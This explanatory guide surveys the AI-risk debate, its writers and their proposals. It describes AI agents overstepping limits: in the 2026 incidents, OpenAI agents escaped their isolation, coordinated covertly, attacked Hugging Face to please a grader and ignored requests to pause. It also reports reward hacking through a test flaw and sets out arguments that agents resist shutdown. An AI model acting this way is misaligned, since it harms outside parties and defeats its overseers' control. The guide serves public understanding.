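# Who is writing about AI risk and what they propose: a guide to surveying the field

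## What the writers are arguing about

AI risk usually means the harm that artificial intelligence does or might do, from biased hiring to human extinction. Writers disagree about how likely each harm is, which deserves attention first, and what companies and governments should do. Since 2023 most of the argument has been about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

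Some of the argument is about systems that may come later. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ, so two writers who give different dates for AGI may have different systems in mind. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work, and it is still a prediction.

### How developers make a frontier model, and why they test it afterwards

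A frontier model starts as an enormous set of random numbers, its parameters or "weights". In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds it a vast amount of text and has it repeatedly guess the next fragment. After each guess, a program adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely next time. Whatever helps the model guess well, such as a fact about chemistry or a rule of grammar, ends up spread across the parameters without an engineer typing it in, and researchers can only partly read the result.

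Pre-training gives the model its basic abilities and takes more money and time than any other stage, as UA.News notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Developers measure the calculation used to train a model, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Lawmakers like this measure because a company can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do.

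After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably do what a user asks. The developer therefore trains it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the developer's training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Much of this later training now aims to produce agents, which are AI systems that can take a series of actions with tools, such as searching the web, running code and editing files, while a chatbot only answers.

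The weak point is the score used in training, because a model learns to do whatever earns points, even if that isn't the intended task. Engineers call this reward hacking, and it grows more elaborate as models improve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which a trained program circled the same few targets to collect points and never finished the course. It also describes an agent asked to recreate a piece of software. The agent found a flaw in its testing interface, used it to copy the original, and received a high reward.

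Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Several companies have published long documents describing how their models should behave, but these are targets for training and don't guarantee the behavior they describe. Developers also can't correct a model by finding and fixing a faulty line of code, as a programmer could with a tax calculator. They therefore have to run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it tests models before release because it does not yet know their abilities. Companies and some lawmakers attach duties to the results of such tests. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, that triggers added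 safeguards.

The limits of evaluations come up throughout the debate. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers prompted it poorly. To measure everything a model can do, companies often test it with the public version's protections switched off.

### Four kinds of harm

In misuse, a person sets out to do harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or making a pathogen, and an AI model helps. The model may be working as its developers built it to. The obvious remedies are to train the model to refuse harmful requests, check who the users are, and keep the model's weights (its trained parameters) private. Developers of open-weight models can't use the last remedy, because anyone can download, run and alter these models, and the developer can't recall them once people have copies.

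Accidents and loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. A small accident might be an AI agent deleting a company's records while tidying them. The most serious case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Writers who expect this often focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then build their own, while people check less and less of the work. People who quote a "p(doom)", a probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, are usually thinking mostly of loss of control.

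Harms from ordinary deployment come from products that companies already sell and people already use, so worrying about them doesn't require a theory of superintelligence. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had dropped a recruiting tool after engineers found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". This category also includes lost jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots, and fraud with cloned voices. Such fraud is plainly misuse as well, but it belongs here because it is already routine, and police and consumer regulators already deal with it.

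Concentration of power is the possibility that a few companies, or one government, come to control a technology that does much of the work of an economy and an army. Better alignment does not help, because a model that faithfully obeys a dictator is well aligned from the dictator's point of view.

This guide separates the four risks because a remedy for one can make another worse, so two writers who both call AI dangerous can still want opposite laws. A government that licenses only a handful of firms to train frontier models may reduce misuse and accidents while giving those firms more power. Publishing the models' weights distributes that power more widely but makes misuse harder to prevent.

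### From a philosopher's book to a one-sentence statement

People have worried about intelligent machines since the beginning of computing, but most of the current debate's vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people would be very hard to correct if its goals differed from theirs, because a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. He wrote before large language models existed, and he argued from general reasoning about goals, without observations of real systems that could support or contradict his conclusions.

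OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about a week later the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit organisation, published an open letter. Its signatories, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories stopped. People who thought AI harmful for other reasons also criticised the letter. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, whose research the letter cited, objected that it focused on imagined future machines and ignored what companies were already doing to workers and to the people whose data they took. The dispute between people concerned with the second kind of harm and those concerned with the third has never fully ended.

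Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published its Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposes no measures, which helps explain how so many people could sign it and why their signatures are a poor guide to what they want done.

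### The incidents of 2026

Until 2026, most evidence about loss of control came from argument or staged experiments. That summer, several companies disclosed that their agents had broken into the systems of outsiders who had no part in any test.

The largest case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a difficult hacking evaluation on several models, mainly an internal research model that it never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions and set up a shared message board inside OpenAI's systems. Many of the agents were stuck. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. They looked for answers elsewhere, and some concluded that Hugging Face might have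 what they needed.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI accepted the count. The attackers reached internal data and service credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models and datasets, SC Media reports in *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. SC Media also reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safety restrictions hindered the work, and it finished the analysis with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

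Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI came forward five days later. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That leaves open whether OpenAI was careless. An OpenAI team had noticed agents posting messages and reaching the internet in late May, but OpenAI says the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not recognise the significance of this.

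OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot". How serious a warning it is depends on what the agents were trying to do, and the best evidence of that is the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. It shows that they were trying to satisfy a grader. Many already had the correct answer and kept attacking because they had read, wrongly, that the grader would also check how they got it. The attack gained them nothing on the test. One agent called it "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and then returned to the goal. None of this looks like a plan to seize power, but hundreds of agents divided up the labour without any person assigning it or choosing the target, which a sceptic could fairly have called science fiction before 2026.

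In an earlier case that became public later, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending was denied access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but found a way in. This happened on 19 June, Australian time, and the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, nonetheless called the situation "obviously unacceptable", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

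The delays did as much political damage as the breach. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but wrote to the Australian agency only on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it. For the debate about AI, though, the important fact is that the agent was looking up statistics. The Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test, so their behaviour can be blamed on the test.

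The other companies' cases look more like accidents during testing. The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a connection was open. One model took credentials from a real company, gained access to a database with several hundred rows of its live data, and kept going even after identifying the company as real in its reasoning. Another published software containing malicious code, which ran on 15 outside systems before the host site removed it. In its reasoning, the model had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was fake. The newest model stopped when it had evidence that its target was real.

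Anthropic is somewhat reassured by that last result, and says the failures were closer to operational mistakes than to misalignment. It also concedes that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May during a test by Irregular, the Israeli security firm whose test environment also figured in Anthropic's cases. Google said that the model stopped when it detected that the companies were real, and that it did no damage. Gulf News's *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google told the three firms and the federal authorities, but told the public only in September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. Meta disclosed a similar case. Little about it is public beyond the company's assurance,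 reported in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), that its AI neither escaped a secure test area nor carried out an advanced attack. The same outlet mentions a fourth incident at Anthropic. Since several victims noticed nothing, the list of known incidents depends heavily on which companies searched their records and chose to disclose what they found.

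### The warnings of 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Adolescence of Technology* at the start of the year. It is a long essay on the dangers of AI and how to reduce them without giving up the benefits. It annoyed some readers who might have been expected to like it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought much of the essay was good but accused Amodei of caricaturing people more worried than he is and of asking for too little.

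By September Amodei had gone further, urging AI companies in a new essay to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI was now helping to build its own successors. He cited the July attack and said a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet, according to the Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman, Elon Musk back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's warning*. That extrapolates far beyond the July attack, in which the agents got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to pause. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Musk endorsed the call to slow down. Amodei also promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access inside an AI company, and called for states, including authoritarian ones, to cooperate. Any such agreement would need verification, a way to check that a company or state is keeping to it.

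Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned days before the essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". President Trump rejected limits on AI development and said he worried more about America losing its lead over China, ETV Bharat reports.

The most recent statements date from 30 November, after both companies had paused or delayed some of their own work. Business Standard summarises them in *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want society to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence. They also want common industry standards, so that a company that spends longer on safety does not fall behind faster rivals. Amodei now says that voluntary measures are not enough and that only a law can make every company comply.

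## Choosing whom to read and what to ask

News outlets quote Altman and Amodei constantly, partly because they run companies that build some of the most capable models. Both know things that outsiders don't, and both have a great deal at stake in how AI is regulated. The news also quotes Musk, Hinton and Bengio, but rarely anyone in Beijing and not many people who think the alarm is misplaced, so putting together a fair reading list takes some deliberate effort.

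### How to build the list

A signature on an open letter is weak evidence of what someone thinks, even though such letters are a convenient source of names. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* notes that the 2023 pause letter carried false signatures, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. The other genuine signers first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign. Some signed to get the attention of regulators or the public, without expecting a pause.

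A good way to choose whom to read is to list the possible responses to AI risk and then find a serious defender of each. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* gives three to start with: slowing development, having governments set rules, or restricting what AI systems can access. But that article is about averting human extinction, so a list built from it alone would miss the people who care most about harms happening now and those who think regulation would do more damage than AI. Both belong on the list, even if the reader expects to disagree with them.

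Careful researchers end up with skewed lists too. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts, chosen for their variety of opinion and background, their seniority, and how easy they were to reach. McLean found more dissent than expected. Seven people accepted, at least partly, the usual story in which a misaligned AI system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight did not necessarily reject it, since not every topic came up in every interview. But everyone McLean approached already took the risk of an existential catastrophe somewhat seriously, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential organisation that many of the interviewees criticised. McLean acknowledges both gaps. The interviews show how specialists disagree with each other, but they can't show whether the group as a whole is wrong.

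Once a name is on the list, it's best to read something the person wrote, or at least a full interview. Someone who read only the headlines about Hinton, for example, would learn that he is worried but not what he wants done. In October 2026 he told the *Telegraph* that people would be "toast" unless developers made AI care about them, and IBTimes UK used the word in its title, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). The following month he told the *Guardian* that he isn't one of those who think disaster is inevitable. He also made a fairly ordinary regulatory proposal: before releasing a model, a company should have to produce convincing statistical evidence that it does more good than harm, much as drug companies must for the US Food and Drug Administration. This comes from a Bulgarian newspaper's account of the interview, 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*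 ("The godfather of modern AI").

It also helps to note in what capacity a person is speaking, because it is easy to mistake the personal demands of a report's chair for positions the report endorses. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, to which about 100 experts contributed. The 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’* (2026). Speaking for himself in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said he wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. He is also co-president of LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build a safer kind of AI. In an open letter to the staff of frontier companies, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he asked them to consider quitting and added that LawZero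 and groups like it need people.

Paul Christiano is even harder to classify as an insider or a critic. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and advises the US government on technology. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's non-profit board and its safety committee, and he observes the commercial company's board without a vote (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). When he joined, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). By November he was saying that AI labs should stop their work on algorithms "right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

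Dates matter more than usual in this field. Bengio told CBS News that the Hugging Face incident had made him expect trouble sooner, and that LawZero had changed its research plans as a result. His September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, is therefore a better place to begin than anything he wrote in 2023.

The list is long enough when each new writer wants the same thing as someone already on it, for the same reasons.

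### Thirty people to start with

The table groups writers to make gaps easy to see, though several people could belong to more than one group. Academic scientists can explain how the systems work without having to defend a product, though some have founded or funded companies. Advocates of a halt take the most drastic position, which is best read in their own words. Philosophers supplied much of the vocabulary that the other groups use. Policy writers know which parts of a government could carry out an idea, a question scientists tend to skip. People worried about extinction most often leave the last four groups off their lists: those who doubt the catastrophic account, critics of present harms, opponents of regulation, and writers in China.

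Each role is listed with the latest year for which there is firm evidence of it. Only five entries are dated 2026, so it is worth checking the others on the employer's website before quoting them, especially government posts, which go out of date fastest.

| Person | Role (latest firm year) | Start with | Main proposal | Employer or financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Academic scientists* | | | | |
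| Geoffrey Hinton | Former University of Toronto professor; Nobel laureate (2026) | Nobel banquet speech (2024) | Approval before release, as for medicines | Left Google in 2023; early investor in the AI company Cohere |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, University of Montreal; co-president, LawZero (2026) | *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* | Stop building more capable systems; develop a safer design | LawZero, which governments and philanthropists fund |
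| Stuart Russell | Professor, University of California, Berkeley (2025) | *Human Compatible* (2019) | Make developers show that a system is safe before release | University |
| *Advocates of a halt* | | | | |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Founder and president of MIRI (2025) | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | A worldwide halt under a treaty | Donor-funded non-profit; their book |
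| Max Tegmark | President, Future of Life Institute (2023) | *Life 3.0* (2017) | Ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | Donor-funded non-profit; the Musk Foundation has been a major donor |
| Anthony Aguirre | Executive director, Future of Life Institute (2023) | *Control Inversion* (2025) | Build AI tools, but no superintelligent agents | As for Tegmark |
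| *Company leaders* | | | | |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic (2026) | *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) | Slower progress, under a law that binds every company | Co-founder of Anthropic, which now has public shareholders |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI (2026) | *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) | Common industry standards and a limit on superintelligence | OpenAI; told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in it |
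| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind (2025) | *60 Minutes* interview (2025) | An international research centre and an inspectorate | Google |
| *Safety and forecasting researchers* | | | | |
| Paul Christiano | Member of OpenAI's non-profit board; US government adviser (2026) | *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* | Labs should stop work on better algorithms | OpenAI board; former OpenAI employee |
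| Daniel Kokotajlo | Executive director, AI Futures Project (2025) | *AI 2027* (2025), with colleagues | Make companies disclose what their internal models can do | Donor-funded non-profit; former OpenAI employee |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director, Center for AI Safety (2025) | *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | Deterrence between rival states | Donor-funded non-profit; adviser to xAI and Scale AI |
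| *Philosophers* | | | | |
| Nick Bostrom | Founder, Macrostrategy Research Initiative (2025) | *Superintelligence* (2014) | Learn to control superintelligence before building it | Research non-profit |
| Toby Ord | Researcher, University of Oxford (2025) | *The Precipice* (2020) | More money and stronger institutions for reducing extinction risks | University; founder of the charity Giving What We Can |
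| William MacAskill | Researcher, Forethought (2025) | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), with Fin Moorhouse | Prepare institutions before AI speeds up research | Donor-funded non-profit |
| *Policy writers* | | | | |
| Helen Toner | Interim executive director, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University (2025) | TED talk on governing AI (2024) | Disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | University think tank; on OpenAI's board until 2023 |
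| Dean Ball | Senior fellow, Foundation for American Innovation (2025) | *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) | Private bodies certify developers, who gain protection from lawsuits | Think tank; former Trump White House adviser |
| *Doubters of the catastrophic account* | | | | |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Professor and researcher, Princeton University (2025) | *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) | Strengthen society's defences; don't restrict who may build models | University; their book and newsletter |
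| Yann LeCun | Professor, New York University; founder, AMI Labs (2025) | *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) | Regulate products and leave research alone | AMI Labs is developing an alternative to language models |
| Gary Marcus | Emeritus professor, New York University (2025) | *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) | A dedicated AI agency that vets products | Books and newsletter; has founded AI companies |
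| *Critics of present harms* | | | | |
| Timnit Gebru | Executive director, Distributed AI Research Institute (2025) | *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), with Bender and others | Companies disclose training data and answer for what their products do | Grant-funded non-profit; formerly at Google |
| Emily Bender | Professor, University of Washington (2025) | *The AI Con* (2025), with Alex Hanna | Disclosure, protection for workers, and less deference to AI marketing | University; her book |
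| Meredith Whittaker | President, Signal Foundation (2025) | *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) | Curb data collection and the power of large technology companies | Non-profit messaging service; formerly at Google |
| *Opponents of regulation* | | | | |
| Marc Andreessen | Partner, Andreessen Horowitz (2025) | *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) | Let companies build as fast as they can | Invests in AI companies |
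| David Sacks | White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency (2025) | *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), with other officials | Light federal rules that override state laws | Venture capitalist |
| *Chinese voices* | | | | |
| Andrew Yao | Professor, Tsinghua University (2025) | *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), with Bengio, Hinton, Xue and others | More safety research, and rules that tighten as models improve | State university |
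| Zeng Yi | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) | Address to the UN Security Council (2023) | Rules agreed through the UN; human control of weapons | State research institute |
| Xue Lan | Professor, Tsinghua University (2025) | *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from a committee he chaired | Rules that officials can adjust quickly; international cooperation | State university; government adviser |

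This list has its own biases. Only four of the thirty people on it are women. Three of the thirty work in China, and almost all the rest work in the United States, Britain or Canada. The Chinese entries tend to be people who publish in English or attend international meetings, and none of them is free to campaign against their government as Yudkowsky or Gebru can.

The table also consists almost entirely of people who think about AI for a living. Gebru's institute published a reply to the pause letter in which she, Bender and two co-authors raised this problem (DAIR, 2023). They named people who ought to have a say but seldom get one, including immigrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI models, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers. Few of these people write policy papers, so unions, court filings and local reporting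 are better sources for their views than lists of AI experts. A reader mainly interested in work or surveillance should probably begin with those sources.

### Five questions for any proposal

Two proposals can use the same word, such as "pause" or "oversight", and ask for very different things. Five questions bring the differences out.

1. Who must act? "Society should slow down" gives nobody a task. A usable answer identifies a company, regulator or legislature that has the power to do what the proposal requires.
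2. What triggers the duty? It might be an amount of training compute, a capability threshold, a product launch or an accident. If honest engineers could disagree about whether a model has crossed the line, the company will usually decide that it hasn't.
3. Who checks? Possible checkers include the company's own staff, an auditor it pays, or a government inspector, and they need access to the right records. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it in July but could not tell who.
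4. What follows a breach? A company might face a fine, a lawsuit, the loss of a licence, or just bad publicity. A penalty smaller than the profit from breaking the rule is a fee.
5. What harm is left uncovered? Every proposal leaves some. That is only a defect if its supporters claim otherwise, or if the remedy makes the uncovered harm worse.

An idea can still be good if some answers are missing. Campaigners often publish their aim first and work out how to achieve it later. But until someone supplies the answers, there isn't much to judge beyond the intention.

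### The questions applied to the 2023 pause letter

The letter is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It is short and famous, and the institute later published enough supporting material for readers to see which answers it had and when it found them.

The institute asked "all AI labs" to pause, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. In its FAQs it described the labs concerned as a very small group, but it didn't name them. It also didn't name a government, or a law under which a government could order a halt. So each company could wait for the others to stop first, while governments waited for the companies.

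The pause would apply to training any system "more powerful than GPT-4". Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of research that the letter cited, objected that nobody could tell what this covered, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQs that the pause could apply to training runs above a certain amount of compute. That is a reasonable fix, but OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 took. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the institute's follow-up brief, had to rely on an outside researcher's estimate. A rival company could not have known for certain whether the pause would apply to its next model.

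It was also unclear when the pause would end. The letter gives a minimum of six months, but in the brief, the institute wanted labs to wait until they had protocols ensuring that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody knew how to show that for a large language model, so taken literally, this condition could have made the pause indefinite. Some people who would support a six-month pause would not support an indefinite one.

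The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but did not say who would verify it. The outside experts in the letter were to audit the safety protocols that labs were supposed to write during the pause, not the pause itself. The institute proposed concrete ways of checking only in the brief, published three weeks later. It recommended that governments monitor compute use in data centres, that sellers of chips and cloud computing check who their customers are, that chips carry software able to alert regulators to unauthorised training runs, and that accredited auditors certify high-risk systems before release. These are serious ideas, but most would have taken far longer than six months to set up, as the institute more or less conceded in its FAQs.

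The letter sets no penalty for labs that ignore its request. A government moratorium would have applied to the labs that complied as well as those that didn't. The brief goes further and proposes a national agency with enforcement powers and strict liability for developers of general-purpose AI, who would have to pay for harm even without proof of carelessness. But liability applies only once someone is harmed, so a company that trained a larger model during the pause and hurt nobody would have owed nothing under that rule.

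Nobody was checking whether the labs paused and there was no penalty for continuing, so they carried on. At the end of May, Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) reported "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". The institute's September press release, Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), lists congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a tougher draft of the EU's AI law. Marcus, quoted in the same release, said there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also signed, recalled wanting to see how people would respond. The letter did well at getting attention, although ChatGPT's popularity might have led to many of those hearings anyway.

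The letter drew its angriest criticism for the harm it didn't cover. In the DAIR reply, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors complained that it addressed none of the damage AI was already doing, which for them also included a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. "None" is a little unfair, because besides the pause the institute had asked for watermarks to identify synthetic media, which the critics themselves supported, and for public institutions to cope with economic disruption. But the pause alone would have helped none of the people the critics had in mind, because every AI product already on sale could have stayed on sale.

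The pause also had a gap that should bother people who fear loss of control. It applied only to large training runs, and the institute made clear that other research could continue. Companies could have spent the six months improving their algorithms, then trained a stronger model with the same compute as soon as the pause ended. Christiano's demand in November 2026 addresses that gap, since he wants the labs to stop their work on algorithms.

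## Finding the beliefs on which the writers divide

Whether someone wants a pause or no new rules usually depends on what they expect AI to do, and they often leave part of that unstated. It helps to write out their argument as premises and a conclusion, then ask which premise an opponent would reject. Two people with opposite demands sometimes disagree about only one premise.

The five arguments below come from people in the table of thirty. Their defenders would all add qualifications, so it's worth reading the originals before quoting anyone.

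### Yudkowsky and Soares: a superintelligence would kill everyone

The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* runs roughly like this:

1. Unless governments stop them, companies will eventually build a superintelligence.
2. Training doesn't let engineers choose a system's goals, so the superintelligence would want things that nobody intended.
3. Most such goals leave no room for people.
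4. In a conflict with humanity, the superintelligence would win.
5. So if anyone builds one with anything like today's methods, everyone dies.

"Wanting" here doesn't have to involve feelings. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, describes its example of Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish defends its pieces and sets traps because this helps it win, and the argument requires only this kind of wanting. MIRI, the authors' institute, believes that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. If so, nobody could build a very capable system that lacked goals.

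Yudkowsky and Soares explain how the goals go wrong by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms that survived and reproduced, yet people ended up craving ice cream and Doritos. Training a system to be helpful might likewise leave it wanting something odd that happened to go along with helpfulness during training. *The problem* (2025), an introduction to the subject that first appeared on MIRI's website, adds that not knowing what the system would want shouldn't reassure us, because most possible goals would be very bad for us. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. A superintelligence, they say, could think far faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent unanticipated weapons.

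Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes, whereas AI companies have thousands of engineers and also have to sell useful products and obey the law. One reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, IABIED, replied to critics under the blog post *Contra Collier on IABIED*. The reviewer would have agreed with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that we all die, but objects that Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show that present methods must fail, while their arguments show only that those methods might fail.

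Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that what they learn may not hold for a system that is strong enough. They compare this to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus answers that they never make clear why they expect such a clean break between the two kinds of system. If ability grows in small steps, each generation can help make the next one safer, but after a sudden jump the first serious failure could kill everyone. I think the real disagreement is over whether to expect such a jump, since many of the book's critics accept that training can go wrong.

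Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that no observation could count against the book's case. They have an interest in rejecting that case, since they founded the AI company Mechanize and critics tell them their work will destroy the world. Their complaint is partly right, because nobody can observe a sudden jump before it happens. The claim about goals can be tested now, though. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents chased a grader's approval in ways OpenAI never wanted, which fits the claim. But the goal was an obvious by-product of how OpenAI scored the agents, and they pursued it rather badly.

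### Hinton, Bengio and Russell: the danger is serious and uncertain

All three are among the authors of *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024). They want different remedies, but they share most of this argument:

1. Companies are building agents that pursue goals, because such agents are useful and profitable.
2. An agent with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
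3. Nobody has a dependable way to make an agent's goals match what people want.
4. Competition punishes a company that waits for one.
5. So people could lose control of AI. Nobody can say how likely this is, but the chance is too large to ignore.

The second premise is Bostrom's old argument, which specialists call "instrumental convergence". Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it's switched off, so the errand alone gives it a reason to stay on. Ngo (2022), in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, tries to connect this reasoning to how developers actually train models, and argues that realistic training could plausibly produce systems with goals people would find very undesirable.

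This argument doesn't need a sudden jump in ability or a near-certain disaster, so it survives most of the objections to Yudkowsky and Soares. It is weaker as a guide to policy, because a government that can't estimate a risk can't easily weigh it against the drawbacks of a rule. Narayanan and Kapoor titled a 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and their list of essays, *At a glance*, sums up the problem as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

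*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial against "doomsday" talk, gives the usual answer in its title: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. That seems right, and it justifies research and cheap precautions. It helps much less in deciding whether to take expensive measures, which carry uncertain risks of their own.

Some people think the whole problem could easily be solved by turning off any system that misbehaves. OpenAI could presumably have switched off the agents that were attacking Hugging Face, but it apparently didn't know they were doing it.

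### Narayanan and Kapoor: AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, "normal" covers electricity and the internet, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor are rejecting the picture of AI as something like a separate species. Their argument is about what happens between an invention and its effects:

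1. AI changes the world mainly when people and organisations put it to use, which takes decades.
2. Ability is different from power. A capable system can do only what people and institutions leave it able to do.
3. Dangerous behaviour will therefore show itself while the harm is still small.
4. So governments and companies should deal with specific risks as they appear, as they have with other powerful technologies.

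Narayanan expanded on the first premise in a Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He sees so many bottlenecks between better models and large effects, good or bad, that he expects the effects to take decades to arrive. An accounting firm, for instance, can't hand its audits to an AI agent until it has worked out who checks the figures and who answers for mistakes.

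But slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. The OpenAI research model that helped attack Hugging Face had no customers.

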